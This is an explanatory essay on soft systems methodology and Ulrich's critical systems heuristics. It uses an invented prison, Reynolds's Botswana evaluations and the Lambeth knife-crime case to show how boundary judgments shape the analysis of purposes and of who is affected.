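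The position holds up so far. Now suppose that the tenant opens the window because the walls are damp. The landlord wants a smaller bill and the tenant wants dry walls, and measurement cannot settle which matters more. It could still show that an hour's airing dries the walls as well as a whole day's, which would leave them much less to argue about. It could also show that two aims conflict, as Checkland found with the farm policy, or what people would have to give up to pursue an aim.

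An analyst can also cheat by claiming, after failing to forecast the temperature, that the purpose was always to forecast the bill. Almost any boundary is adequate for some purpose, so the test is useful only if people state the purpose before they see the result.

Leaving an effect out of a report can also imply either that there was none or only that the writers didn't count it. The original appraisal at Haydon Bridge followed a rule that excluded wider economic effects, so a shopkeeper could object only that the rule was bad. The later evaluators thought such effects unlikely, which a shopkeeper could dispute with the shop's accounts.

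## How does soft systems methodology compare rival views of one situation?

People can't test whether a boundary is adequate until someone has stated a purpose, and in an argument the purposes often go unstated. A prison officer and a prison teacher may argue about workshop hours for years without mentioning that they disagree about what prisons are for. With soft systems methodology (SSM), they can write down both purposes, work out what each would require, and use the results to question how their prison currently runs.

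Checkland and John Poulter, a consultant, describe four activities: finding out about the situation, building models, using the models to question the situation, and defining or taking action to improve it. People move back and forth among these, since debating a model often shows that they need to find out more. An earlier version had seven stages. Checkland says it fell from favour because people could mistake it for a fixed procedure.

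### Finding out

Checkland and Poulter give the example of a school whose new headteacher has to decide who should provide the meals. The school has overspent its budget, and the county's catering company holds a contract that comes up for renewal every year. One of the company's employees is leaving to start her own business and wants the contract. The staff disagree, the parents want more nutritious food at the same price, and the pupils like burgers and chips. The chairman of the governors, who runs a catering company himself, urges the headteacher to be entrepreneurial.

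An analyst would draw all this as a rich picture, an informal sketch of the people, their relationships and their concerns, and then ask those people to correct it. A drawing can show many relationships at once, which is hard to do in prose.

Three written analyses go with the picture. Analysis One covers the study itself: who asked for it, who is carrying it out, and who might have a stake in the issue. The practitioner compiles the list of possible "issue owners" and should look well beyond the client. In a study of a community centre in Liverpool, Checkland's team listed the city's social services department, although nobody there yet saw its relationship with the centre as an issue. The list is a boundary judgment because it can include people who do not know that there is a problem, but only if the practitioner thinks of them.

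Analysis Two covers the local culture: the roles people hold, how others expect them to behave, and the standards others judge them by. In Analysis Three, the analyst studies power by asking what a person must have to get things done or stop them. In one consultancy, a manager tried to win an argument by telling a colleague, "you're NKT; I'm KT". KTs had known Tom, the firm's late founder, and NKTs had not. Checkland and Poulter concluded that only changes the KTs supported were likely to be feasible there.

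### Writing a root definition

A root definition briefly states what a purposeful system does, how, and why, under one worldview. The usual formula is "do P, by Q, in order to help achieve R". For example, a householder might paint the garden fence (P) by hand (Q) to improve the look of the property (R). Q has to be a believable way of doing P. Checkland and Poulter would not easily accept "asking patients for their views" as a complete way to define health-care needs, presumably because patients can need treatment for conditions they haven't noticed.

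The analyst then checks the definition against six elements, whose initials spell CATWOE. Customers benefit or suffer from the activity, and actors carry it out. The transformation is the change the activity makes, and the worldview is the outlook that makes this change worthwhile. The owner is whoever could stop the activity, and the environment is whatever is taken as given.

People often get the transformation wrong. The output must be the same thing as the input, in a different state. Checkland complains of analysts who turn "need for food" into "food", although a need cannot become food.

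*Reflections on CATWOE, a Soft Systems Methodology Technique for Systems Design* (Bergvall-Kåreborn, Mirijamdotter and Basden, 2003) traces the CATWOE list to a 1976 paper by Smyth and Checkland. The list grew out of intuition, practical experience and the systems theory of the day. The hypothesis was that every well-formed root definition would contain all six elements. To test it, the researchers checked a range of definitions for missing elements and asked whether each omission had affected the project. Checkland later reported that the analysis had suffered whenever an element was missing.

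This was a sensible way to check a checklist, but it provides only modest evidence. Somebody had to judge whether an analysis had "suffered", and if they already believed in the six elements, they might have been quick to blame a missing one. Looking only for those six also could not reveal a seventh element that every definition lacked.

### One prison, two systems

Prisons are a standard example in writing on SSM. Vanguard Method's *Peter Checkland* quotes the British systems scientist Mike Jackson, who considers a prison in terms of punishment, rehabilitation and the protection of society. Here are root definitions based on the first two, for an invented prison that holds 600 people.

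Seen as punishment, prison is a system owned by Parliament in which prison officers make convicted people serve their sentences, by confining them for the term the court has set, in order to give wrongdoing the penalty it deserves.

In the rehabilitation view, the prison's governor owns a system meant to reduce crime. Teachers and probation officers prepare prisoners to live within the law by training them and finding them work and housing.

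The table has an entry for each of the six elements and for the three measures of performance that Checkland recommends for any model. Efficacy is whether the activity produces its intended result, efficiency is whether it does so with the fewest resources, and effectiveness is whether the result serves the larger aim.

| | Punishment | Rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who gain | People harmed by the crimes; citizens who want justice done | Prisoners; people they might otherwise harm |
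| Customers who lose | Prisoners | People harmed by the crimes who think the prisoner got off lightly |
| Actors | Prison officers | Teachers, probation officers |
| Transformation | People with a sentence to serve become people who have served it | People likely to reoffend become people able to live within the law |
| Worldview | Wrongdoing deserves a penalty, whatever happens afterwards | People can change, and helping them to do so prevents harm |
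| Owner | Parliament, which could abolish prison sentences | The governor, who could cancel the courses |
| Environment | Sentence lengths, the number of cells, laws on the treatment of prisoners | Sentence lengths, security rules, local rents, employers' willingness to hire |
| Efficacy | Did they serve the whole sentence? | Do they have the skills, work and housing they need when they leave? |
| Efficiency | Cost per day in custody | Cost per person who leaves prepared |
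| Effectiveness | Do people think that justice was done? | Do former prisoners commit fewer crimes? |

Suppose 60 of the 600 prisoners go out to jobs in the town each weekday. They may be the prison's best result under the rehabilitation definition, but under the punishment definition the prison is failing to confine a tenth of its prisoners during working hours. Now suppose half the officers catch flu, and the governor cancels all classes and outside work and keeps everybody locked in. The prison's punishment figures improve because it now confines all 600 with fewer staff, but nobody is learning or going to work.

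People's roles also differ between the columns. Someone a prisoner robbed gains from the punishment system and may lose from the rehabilitation system. The officers carry out punishment, but in the rehabilitation system their security rules are part of the environment, which the teachers have to work around. The time boundary changes too. The punishment system's work ends when a prisoner is released, whereas nobody can tell whether rehabilitation has worked until some time after that.

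### Using the models to ask questions

The next step is to turn each definition into an activity model, a set of linked actions that people would have to take if the definition were true. Checkland and Poulter suggest about seven actions per model. For rehabilitation, somebody would have to find out what each prisoner needs, check how much of the sentence is left, hire teachers, run the courses, arrange work and housing, and keep in touch after release. Arrows show which actions depend on others, such as planning a course, which requires knowing how long the prisoner will stay. Every model also has a monitoring part, in which somebody applies the three measures and acts if the results are poor.

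The group then takes each action in the model and asks whether anybody does it in the real prison, who does it, how, and who else could. If they ask who arranges housing, they may find that prison staff and council staff each think the other does. The group can also find gaps using the punishment model. If the penalty is partly for the sake of people harmed by the crime, somebody ought to tell them when it ends, and perhaps nobody does.

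As in the Concorde example, such a gap is only a point for discussion, and the group may decide that it is happy not to do something the model includes.

Early users of SSM tended to model the departments an organisation already had. A distribution manager at a manufacturing company kept describing how his own department worked, so he ended up comparing the department with itself. Checkland found it more useful to include some models that cut across departments. At a petrochemical company, he modelled "a system to innovate". People in research, production and marketing were already doing parts of it, but other parts were missing. For the prison, "a system to house people after release" would cross the boundaries between the prison, the probation service and the council.

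### Boundary judgments inside CATWOE

Two analysts can fill in all six elements of CATWOE correctly and still leave out different people. Much of this problem comes from the word "customers", which suggests shoppers. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues found that the word led analysts to look for benefits and neglect harms, so these researchers generally prefer words such as "beneficiary" and "victim".

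Drexel University's teaching page *Root Definitions* tells students that every change has winners and losers, and that their job is to make clear who they are. Yet when it defines a system in which traffic wardens penalize parking that endangers pedestrians, it lists only the pedestrians as customers. The drivers who pay the fines appear under environment, as a powerful lobby that could get in the way. Similarly, in a second definition, for making driving less attractive than public transport, the page notes that financial incentives alone would affect poor drivers but not wealthy ones, and lists this as a constraint on the system rather than a harm to the poor drivers.

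Analysts also have to decide how far to trace a system's effects. In 1979 Checkland called it a common mistake to count people whom a system affects only "at several removes". He held that the customers of a production-planning system are the people who carry out production, not the shoppers who eventually buy the goods. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues reply that indirect effects often decide whether a system succeeds, and cite a railway ticketing system in France that affected passengers, ticket-office staff and trade unions. The table above omits a prisoner's daughter, who loses a parent for the length of the sentence, and an analyst who followed Checkland's advice strictly might keep her out.

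The environment contains whatever the analyst has decided not to question. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues noticed that many studies list the same few items there, such as company resources and existing structure. They recommend separating constraints that nature imposes, such as gravity, from those that people have made and could change. When they did this themselves, things that had looked fixed often turned out to be rules or habits. For example, a government can build more cells or send fewer people to prison, even though the number of cells may seem fixed to a prison governor.

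They also found that analysts usually name someone with formal authority as the owner. A restaurant's legal owner can close it, but a famous chef can, in effect, close it too by walking out. Prison officers could stop either of our two systems by going on strike, although neither definition includes this possibility.

The P, Q and R formula makes such omissions easier because it doesn't require the analyst to name the people involved. "Detain offenders, by locking them up, in order to do justice" satisfies the formula without identifying who does the locking up, who could stop it, or who else it hurts. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues observe that Checkland increasingly relied on the formula, and warn that using it in place of CATWOE could harm the analysis.

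Mingers complained in 1992 that CATWOE had no theory behind it. Basden and Wood-Harper (2006), in *A philosophical discussion of the root definition in soft systems thinking*, try to supply one by reworking each element using the ideas of Herman Dooyeweerd, a Dutch philosopher who held that everything has many distinct aspects, including the economic, legal and ethical. An analyst who considered each aspect of the prison would have to ask what it costs, what the law requires, and what the prison owes the people inside. This might well bring the prisoner's daughter into the analysis. But it replaces six elements with a longer, more abstract list, and somebody still has to decide which answers matter.

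### An arrangement people can live with

The officer and the teacher have now seen both models, and they still disagree about what prisons are for. The debate in SSM aims at an accommodation, a version of the situation that people with different worldviews can all live with, so the two don't have to agree. Checkland and Poulter say that much of the writing about the method wrongly assumes the aim is consensus. They regard true consensus as rare, and think it usually occurs on matters that nobody feels strongly about.

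Their best example comes from Britain's coal strikes. During the strikes, members of the miners' union still went down every mine each day to run the pumps that kept it from flooding. The two sides were fighting over pay, but neither was willing to destroy the industry.

A change must be arguably desirable in light of the models and culturally feasible for these people with their history. At a company that both published and printed magazines, the publishers and printers often argued about where to print. Merging the two sides was not an option. After discussions held with models pinned up around the room, the company set up a small unit staffed part-time by people from both sides. The chief executive hoped the unit would lead to a more effective relationship between them.

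In our prison, the officer and the teacher might agree that prisoners can take outside jobs only in the last six months of a sentence, and only after the prison has told the people they harmed. The officer can still regard the earlier years as the punishment, and the teacher gets some prisoners into work before release. Neither has changed their mind about what a prison is for. But nobody has yet asked the prisoners whether they could accept this arrangement.

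### Who takes part in the debate?

From 1979 onwards, critics including Thomas and Lockett, Mingers and Jackson argued that soft systems thinkers assumed too much about debate. Not everyone is willing and able to discuss things freely with people who have power over them, as Smith and Midgley (2024) summarise the criticism in *Accommodation and critique*. Privilege and coercion can distort a discussion in ways that are hard to detect. Dwivedi and Midgley, in *Festschrift for Mike Jackson*, date Jackson's criticism to 1982–85 and note that it later informed his framework for matching systems methods to situations.

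Suppose the practitioner does invite a prisoner to the debate. The prisoner may praise the workshops and say nothing about an officer who hits people, because that officer will be on duty in the evening. This can happen without anyone making a threat. The Venezuelan systems thinker Ramsés Fuenmayor made the general point that we can't assume communication is open just because nobody has complained of coercion.

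The feasibility test gives the critics another argument. When Checkland and Poulter first worked in the National Health Service in the early 1970s, they found that no change in an acute hospital would be accepted without the senior consultants' support, so they treated winning it as essential. This was good advice for getting something done, but it gave the consultants, unlike the hospital's porters, a veto over what could count as a feasible improvement.

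Flood and Jackson (1991) criticised SSM as consensual and inclined to support the status quo, according to *Soft systems methodology a process view*. Checkland could fairly object to "consensual", since he firmly distinguished accommodation from consensus, but that distinction doesn't answer the charge that SSM is inclined to support the status quo. An accommodation may protect the existing order even better than a consensus would, because nobody has to be persuaded that the order is right. Fuenmayor and his colleagues went further and rejected accommodations altogether, arguing that they always fall short of radical change.

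Checkland replied that calling SSM "conservative" or "emancipatory" confuses methodology with method. A methodology is a set of principles, while a method is what a particular user does with them in a particular situation. One user's study may be conservative and another's radical, so neither label describes SSM itself.

He is partly right. SSM leaves plenty of room for radical questions, and a bold user will ask them. A practitioner could write a third root definition from a prisoner's point of view: a system to keep poor people out of sight, by locking them up, in order to reassure voters. Checkland and Poulter recommend trying some "outrageous" definitions when a study becomes dull.

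But the feasibility test is one of the principles, not something that a timid user adds. Checkland is also inconsistent. In his reply he said that no generalization about a methodology in use deserves to be taken seriously, yet he and Poulter promise that even rough-and-ready use of SSM will improve people's thinking. If we can credit SSM with better discussions, we can also ask whether it tends to favour some participants.

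Smith and Midgley defend accommodation on different grounds. They accept that putting it first can weaken a reform, because the reformers have to keep the support of conservative participants. But they argue that people who refuse every accommodation cannot improve anything, so a practitioner needs both criticism and accommodation, even though the two conflict. For example, someone who thinks the prison should not exist could reject the agreement about outside jobs as a way of making the prison respectable, but the prisoners who would have gone out to work would meanwhile stay in their cells.

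This is a good reason to accept some accommodations, but it doesn't establish who should be party to them. In SSM, prisoners join the debate if the practitioner puts them on the list of issue owners and the governor lets them attend. If either decides otherwise, the prisoners have no way within the method to challenge the decision.

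## What do Ulrich's twelve boundary questions ask?

Three of Ulrich's twelve questions are about the affected, so anyone who answers all twelve has to write something about the prisoners, even if only that nobody consulted them. The questions still would not get the prisoners into an SSM debate.

Ulrich sorts the questions into four groups, which he calls sources of motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. The table paraphrases the checklist from Ulrich's *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* in plainer words.

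| Source | Role | Concern | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1. Beneficiary: whose interests does the plan serve? | 2. Purpose: what consequences should follow from it? | 3. Measure of improvement: how can anyone tell whether the consequences, taken together, make things better? |
| Power | 4. Decision-maker: who could change that measure? | 5. Resources: which conditions of success does the decision-maker control? | 6. Decision environment: which conditions of success does the decision-maker not control? |
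| Knowledge | 7. Expert: whose knowledge and experience do the planners use? | 8. Expertise: what counts as relevant knowledge? | 9. Guarantor: what do the planners rely on as assurance that the plan will work? |
| Legitimacy | 10. Witness: who speaks for those the plan affects but does not involve? | 11. Emancipation: what chance do the affected have to object, and to live by ideas other than the planners'? | 12. Worldview: which competing ideas of improvement get a hearing, and how do people reconcile them? |

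Each question also has an "ought" form (whose interests *should* the plan serve?), so a full set has twenty-four answers.

### A role, a concern and a difficulty

Every row starts with some people, moves to their concerns, and ends with a problem those concerns create. Ulrich uses this pattern because we need to know who decided what a plan takes into account and what happens when people disagree about it, as well as what is on the list. The roles are not job titles, and one person can hold several.

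Our invented prison plans to let 60 prisoners go out to work. The prisoners benefit, and so do the people they might otherwise harm. The purpose is to reduce crime. But a job that suits a prisoner may worry the people who live near the workplace, so somebody has to choose a measure that takes account of both.

In the power row, Ulrich defines the decision-maker as whoever can change the measure of improvement. This may not be the person who signs the order. If the ministry judges prisons by how many inmates escape and the governor cannot change that measure, the governor runs the scheme but is not its decision-maker in Ulrich's sense.

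The decision environment fits the pattern less well, because a limit on someone's control doesn't look like a clash of concerns. Ulrich and Reynolds explain it by accountability. Some conditions of success should be outside the decision-maker's control, because otherwise everyone else would depend entirely on the decision-maker. For example, if a prison governor could dismiss the prison inspector, inspections would not hold the governor to account.

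They want experts to have some independence for the same reason, and they warn users about false guarantors. People commonly rely on agreement among experts, stakeholder involvement, political support or their own experience. Any of these can reassure people without guaranteeing much, especially if the experts cannot admit that other views might be valid.

### Why "is" and "ought"?

Ulrich calls the "is" answers an actual map and the "ought" answers an ideal map. Both maps can include statements about facts and about values. For example, "The ministry cares more about escapes than about reoffending" belongs on the actual map because it reports values the ministry already holds. The statement "We should find out how many prisoners have a home to go to" is about which facts ought to count, so it belongs on the ideal map.

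The ideal map shows the standpoint from which someone judges a plan. An inspector who writes only "this prison is failing" seems to be reporting a fact. If the inspector first writes that a prison ought to prepare people for release, a reader who thinks prisons are for punishment can see exactly where they disagree. Ulrich describes this as evaluating a claim "without any illusion of objectivity".

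The maps often differ. A difference shows where someone needs to explain their position, but it doesn't prove that the plan is at fault, because the ideal may be unwise. In *Critical Systems Heuristics: a Systematic Review* (2023), Hutcheson, Morton and Blair cite a study of water governance in Australia that used the comparison to identify what had helped community-based policies succeed and what was keeping them from doing better.

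Ulrich and Reynolds recommend that groups begin with the ideal map. Strangers often find it easier to describe what they hope for than to analyze what is wrong, and doing so builds a little trust. When they turn to the actual situation, they have already stated the standards they will judge it by.

### Why do the last three questions concern the affected?

The first nine questions are about the people involved in the plan. Planners could answer all nine honestly and agree with one another even if the plan ruined someone none of them had met. In the last three questions, which concern legitimacy, they have to state the moral basis on which they expect outsiders to tolerate the consequences.

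Ulrich and Reynolds treat these questions, unlike Churchman's last three categories, as part of what makes something a system, as much as its purpose and resources. On this view, a description of a prison that omits the people it affects is incomplete as well as unfair to them.

The witness question asks whom the planners treat as having a legitimate stake, and who argues for those who cannot speak for themselves. In a 2001 version, Ulrich counted disabled people, the unborn and non-human nature among those who cannot. The question also applies to the prisoner's daughter, whom Checkland's advice might have kept out of the analysis. Somebody has to speak for her and explain what entitles them to do so.

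Ulrich uses "emancipation" in a fairly specific sense, to mean freedom from the "premises and promises" of the people who made the plan. He includes promises because planners can impose benefits as well as harms. A prisoner might not want to become the employable person the workshop promises to produce, and the question is whether anyone would listen to that objection. The worldview question follows because the officer, the teacher and the prisoner may have three different ideas of a better prison and no occasion to compare them.

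The answers can still be bad. For example, a prison governor could name the chaplain as witness for the prisoners' families, even though the chaplain has never met any of them.

### The eternal triangle

A full set of answers makes up a reference system, the context someone assumes when judging whether a claim is sound. People who use different reference systems often think they are disputing the facts when they are talking about different things. The answers also depend on one another. If the prison adds local residents to its beneficiaries, it probably needs a new measure of improvement, and then perhaps new expertise to apply it. Users therefore work through the questions several times, and can start with whichever seems easiest.

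Ulrich uses the term "eternal triangle" for the way boundary judgments, facts and values depend on one another. Reasoning with the triangle means examining each of the three in turn in light of the other two.

Suppose the governor judges the outside jobs by what happens up to the day of release. The relevant facts are how many prisoners come back on time and what the transport costs, and the relevant values are security and economy. If the governor extends the boundary to two years after release, new facts become relevant, such as how many former prisoners have work and how many have been convicted again.

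If fewer of those who went out to work have new convictions, a governor who used to care about the cost per day in custody may start to care about the cost per crime prevented. After this change of values, the governor needs to check the facts again, because the prison may have chosen the people least likely to reoffend anyway. The change also moves the boundary again. If the aim is to prevent crimes, the system should include people in the town, some of whom may have wanted those jobs.

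The triangle is about whether facts are relevant, not whether they are true. It also has no set stopping point, since each pass around it can start another, but people who have to act can at least state which pass they stopped on.

He sometimes stretches the idea to treat every failure of argument as a boundary judgment. On this view, planners who agree that something matters but handle it badly, through ignorance or error, have in effect left it out. This is a useful warning against consulting people and then ignoring them. But if the governor writes 12 convictions instead of 21, someone needs to correct the figure, and calling the mistake a boundary judgment doesn't help anyone find it.

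### Why twelve?

CSH takes its philosophy from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who argued that we can experience the world only through forms that the mind supplies, such as space and time. Kant also listed twelve categories, including unity and causality.

Flood and Jackson explain Ulrich's reasoning in a 1991 article that applies CSH to police strategy on knives and other weapons. Space and time were enough for mapping the objects of Newton's physics, but Ulrich reasoned that anyone mapping social affairs also needs purposefulness, because people have intentions and a plan means something to them.

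He then adapted three of Kant's ideas, each paired with a question. The idea of the World ("What can I know?") becomes the systems idea, a reminder that no plan includes everything relevant. The idea of Man ("What might I do?") becomes the moral idea, a reminder that plans to improve people's lives have moral defects, which planners can see best by considering the people affected. The idea of God ("What may I hope?") becomes the guarantor idea. Nothing can guarantee that a plan will make things better, so planners should collect as many imperfect assurances as they can and keep doubting them.

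These are reasons to ask about purposes, omissions, victims and guarantees, but they do not explain why there are twelve questions. In Flood and Jackson's account, there are twelve because Ulrich asks three questions about each of four roles, so adding a fifth role would make fifteen.

One online introduction, *Critical Systems Heuristics*, makes Ulrich's questions sound closer to Kant's twelve categories of knowledge than they are by describing CSH as based partly on those categories. Both sets have four groups of three, but that doesn't show that the questions come from the categories, and Kant's table has no entry for a beneficiary or a witness. Kant's list is not secure either. Basmaci (2024), in *Circumventing the Metaphysical Deduction*, calls its derivation one of the least convincing arguments in the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

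The number more likely comes from Churchman, whose twelve planning categories already fell into four groups of three. Ulrich's first nine questions roughly follow Churchman's first nine categories.

The twelve questions do not need a proof that they are necessary, so the lack of one does not matter. Ulrich and Reynolds describe the questions as grounded in a reconstruction of Kant, but tell readers they can skip it, because trying the questions will show whether they make a difference. Elstob (1998), reviewing Ulrich's *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning*, takes "heuristic" as a deliberate contrast with "theoretical" and finds Ulrich content to keep methods because they are useful. Ulrich himself claims only that the four basic issues are essential in "most (if not all)" situations, which is weaker than what a proof of necessity would establish.

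Treating the twelve questions as a checklist that a user may lengthen is therefore more sensible. A thirteenth question could cover actors, the people who carry out the work, whom CATWOE includes but who have no obvious place in Ulrich's table. For example, the officer who walks the working prisoners to the bus did not design the scheme and cannot change its measure of success. One user might list that officer as a resource, another as an expert, and another among the affected.

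A single list may also not suit everybody. Vega Romero (2002), in *The Relevance Ulrich's Critical Systems*, was looking for a way to evaluate Colombian health services and drew on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. He welcomed the way Ulrich brings the involved and the affected face to face, but objected that Ulrich assumes a universal kind of reasoner and absorbs people's different views into a single body of moral knowledge.

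This applies less to Ulrich's later writing, which counts it as progress when people merely understand why they disagree. Still, everyone who uses the list gets the same questions. In a later project in Guyana, where legitimacy rests with the village elders, the questions about legitimacy drew relatively few answers.

### Four uses, none of which settles a boundary

Ulrich distinguishes four uses of the questions. Ideal mapping needs only the "ought" form, and its guiding question is "What is our vision?" In evaluation, people add the "is" answers and ask how satisfied they are with the present situation. In reframing, they write another set of answers based on a different view of which context matters, then reconsider the original claim. In the prison example, the second set might take the neighbours' point of view. The fourth use, challenge, is for dealing with people who will not disclose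 their boundary judgments, and its guiding question is "Don't you claim too much?"

The questions do not produce the correct boundary in any of these cases. Ulrich and Reynolds report that people often misread CSH as a technique for setting boundaries, when its purpose is to reveal them and keep them open to review. A ministry that answered all twelve questions and treated the answers as settled would close those judgments to discussion, and it could show the completed form to anyone who complained.

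A student who had used the questions in research interviews told Ulrich that people liked the idea, but that the questions were wordy and hard to use for those who need to question experts. Ulrich replied that the questions are exactly as long as they have to be, and that most people can drop the definitions once they have grasped the point. He cares about the intent of each category, not the term for it.

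Reynolds shortens the four groups of questions to who gets what, who owns what, who does what, and who gets affected. Hutcheson and colleagues suspect that critical systems heuristics has seen only modest use partly because its ideas are complex. Their database search found 111 documents on it, compared with 1,250 on soft systems methodology.

### Three projects in Botswana

In the 1990s, Reynolds used CSH to evaluate three projects in Botswana, none of which had used it themselves. In these projects, the government and foreign donors were trying out participatory planning, which relies less on large surveys and more on what local people know and want. Botswana owes much of its wealth to diamonds, but over two-thirds of its population then lived in the countryside and depended on its grazing, crops and wildlife.

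He started with his own ideal map. He defined the system as one that would improve the appraisal of natural resources through participatory planning, to relieve rural poverty and protect the environment. The table condenses his twelve answers in the same layout as the questions.

| Source | Role | Concern | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | The rural poor, future generations and non-human nature | To plan the use of natural resources around the needs of the vulnerable | Measuring whether rural poverty falls and natural resources improve |
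| Power | People who use the communal land | Money, staff and social networks | Keeping some things outside their control: affected interest groups, and experts who do not answer to them |
| Knowledge | The same land users, with advice from scientists and others | Rural people's knowledge, skill in working across disciplines, social and environmental responsibility | Finding competent knowledge without trusting only statistics, only good facilitation or only the loudest voice |
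| Legitimacy | Citizens collectively, for everyone affected now or later | Openness to challenge from those who lose, including private landowners and the diamond industry | Managing the conflict between growth, privatization and fencing on one side and poor people's livelihoods and nature on the other |

The last three questions, in the legitimacy row, protect whoever a design leaves out, which can include even the rich when the design is for the poor. Rural people already hold the first three roles in this ideal, so the people who need a witness include landowners and diamond companies that compete for the communal land.

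Reynolds then mapped who actually held the four roles and found much the same arrangement in all three projects. Rural people held none of the roles, although the ideal map gives them three. Government departments were the immediate beneficiaries, on the understanding that they acted for the rural population. Donor agencies provided the resources and were the decision-makers. Consultants were the experts, and non-governmental organisations were the witnesses for poor people, future generations and nature.

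To fill in the rest, he interviewed 78 people connected with the projects. He asked what they saw as their main role, their main concerns and the key problems in fulfilling that role, then how they saw everybody else's. He used these questions instead of reading out the twelve. He turned the answers into "is" and "ought" maps, which he kept updating and used as prompts in later conversations.

The first project, a pilot of participatory rural appraisal, taught local government field officers to run meetings with villagers. Its measures of success were how many people took part and how many self-help schemes they started. On Reynolds's ideal map, the measure is whether people are less poor, so the pilot could have fully met its own measures without reducing poverty.

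Meanwhile, government policy favoured fencing and privatizing communal land, and Reynolds pointed to a large body of data and experience associating that policy with rural poverty since the mid-1970s. This association does not prove that fencing made people poor, but counting who came to meetings could not show whether it did. Many of those involved believed that government handouts had made rural people passive and that the state should step back. Reynolds thought this view neglected the question of who controls the land.

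The second, the Natural Resource Management Project, supported local schemes for managing resources such as wildlife. The main beneficiaries appeared to be the schemes' managers. The key measure was the number of schemes, which the project took as a sign that ministries were working together. Reynolds asked whether the schemes were bypassing the ministries, whether they served the very poor, and whether short-term donor money was letting the government spend its own money elsewhere.

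In the Botswana Range Inventory and Monitoring Project, the immediate beneficiaries were policy advisers who wanted better-coordinated planning. The project was based in the Ministry of Agriculture, where free-market policies and rangeland fencing dominated, and it relied on economic measures such as agricultural output. It used rural people's knowledge mainly to check remote sensing data, although on the ideal map these people are the ones who decide.

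Ulrich and Reynolds are right to phrase many of these criticisms as questions. The gap between the maps shows that a project was counting something other than what Reynolds would have counted, but not that it failed the poor. An economist at the ministry could reply that higher agricultural output is how rural people escape poverty, and answering that would require figures on their incomes. Ulrich and Reynolds also note that their summaries leave out the projects' creative side, which the reports to staff described.

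The evaluation also had boundaries, since Reynolds wrote most of the critique from his own reflection on his notes. He did send interim reports to those involved for comment, and he took the main issues to a seminar at the University of Botswana with more than 50 participants. Each report began with his view of the issues and of his own role.

He also wrote in his field notes that the choice of whom to interview assumed that government departments would properly represent the rural poor, and that non-governmental organisations would do so where the departments fell short. His finding that the benefits went first to officials is a reason to doubt that the departments would properly represent the poor, and his readers can raise that doubt because he wrote the assumption down.

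## How can people without expertise challenge an expert's boundary?

Few experts write down their assumptions as Reynolds did. A villager who suspects that a farming plan leaves something out usually has to challenge an agronomist who knows far more about crops and hasn't declared any assumptions. For such cases Ulrich proposed a way of arguing that he called the polemical employment of boundary judgments, and later emancipatory boundary critique. Without knowing any agronomy, the villager can point out that the plan depends on an undeclared boundary judgment and that somebody could draw the boundary elsewhere.

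### The argument in steps

We can reconstruct the argument from Ulrich's 2005 introduction to CSH and Flood and Jackson's article on police strategy.

1. Every claim about what to do rests on boundary judgments.
2. Expertise cannot justify these judgments. An agronomist's training helps in predicting a harvest, but not in deciding whether the size of the harvest is the right way to judge a plan.
3. Experts and other people are therefore equals where boundary judgments are concerned.
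4. A critic can put forward a different boundary judgment and admit that it is only a personal view. It doesn't have to be better than the expert's, so long as it lets everyone see that there is an option.
5. An expert who presented the claim as objective must then qualify it, or defend its boundary on some ground other than expertise.

Flood and Jackson also describe boundary judgments as "justification break-offs", because they mark the point where planners stop giving reasons to the people a plan affects. For example, a planner may have good reasons for forecasting higher incomes but no reason for counting income and leaving out hours of work. In Flood and Jackson's account, experts who still appeal to their expertise at this point are being dogmatic or cynical, and disqualify themselves.

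Flood and Jackson's own case shows how proposing an alternative can reveal a choice that experts have made. Police in Lambeth, in south London, wanted to bring schools, churches, councils and others together to reduce the carrying of knives. They traditionally judged success by crime statistics. Flood and Jackson asked what would follow if the plan were also supposed to benefit the people who carried knives or attacked others. Unemployment, bad housing and poor schooling would then become things to change, rather than part of the plan's environment. A reader can reject the idea of helping attackers and still see that the police had made a choice about whom the plan should benefit. But Flood and Jackson worked through the boundary questions themselves, and no knife carrier used them to confront the police. The article therefore illustrates the reasoning but doesn't test whether the people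 affected can use it.

Ulrich and Reynolds list four forms a challenge can take: a suggestion, a doubt, a contradiction or a what-if question. Asking "What if we also counted people without land?" is less risky for the critic than saying "This plan will not help people without land", because the second is a claim, and the expert can ask what boundary judgments it rests on.

### What Ulrich took from Kant

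The word "polemical" comes from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, which discusses disputes about matters such as God and the soul. If somebody claims to have proved that God does not exist, a believer only has to show that the opponent cannot know this, not prove that God exists. Flood and Jackson explain that an argument is polemical in Kant's sense if its only purpose is to criticize a claim that someone has asserted dogmatically.

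Ulrich gives critics of plans the same modest task, so they don't have to show that a plan will fail. But Kant was writing about questions on which he thought nobody could have theoretical knowledge. Agronomists know a lot about crops, so a critic of a farming plan isn't always in the believer's position.

### How is this different from Habermas?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also wanted people to settle practical questions by argument, and asked what would make their agreement trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his ideal as inclusive discussion, free of social and economic pressures, among people who treat each other as equals. In what he called the ideal speech situation, everyone has the same chance to take part and only the better argument counts.

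A village meeting with a government planner is far from an ideal discussion. The villagers may accept the plan because the same government pays for their school. In *Critically Systemic Discourse*, Ulrich gave three reasons why discussion cannot fully validate a claim. People rarely reach consensus. When they do, it validates their assumptions only if the conditions were close to ideal. Even then, they will have relied on boundary judgments that they could not completely justify.

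Ulrich therefore proposed using discussion only to criticize claims, which requires much less than ideal conditions. Pressure makes people's agreement suspect, but someone under pressure can still correctly point out that a plan ignores half the village.

A defender of Habermas could reply that he never expected real meetings to be ideal. Doughty (2002) treats the ideal speech situation as a standard for judging our present shortcomings, and Flyvbjerg, in *Ideal Theory, Real Rationality*, reports that Habermas saw power as a threat to reasoned communication in modern society. On this reading, the two approaches are compatible. Villagers could use Habermas's standard to explain why nobody should trust the meeting's result, and Ulrich's questions to say something useful during the meeting.

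Ulrich's approach also needs fair conditions. According to Flood and Jackson, a plan in his original framework counts as rational only if the involved and the affected agree on it. Later he left the final choice of boundary to democratic institutions. Pressure can distort an agreement or a vote, so although his argument avoids Habermas's problem when people criticize a boundary, the problem returns when a decision has to be made.

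### Symmetry of critical competence

Ulrich hopes his approach will give people "symmetry of critical competence", an equal ability to question the boundary judgments behind a claim. The planner will still know more about soil and have more influence with the ministry.

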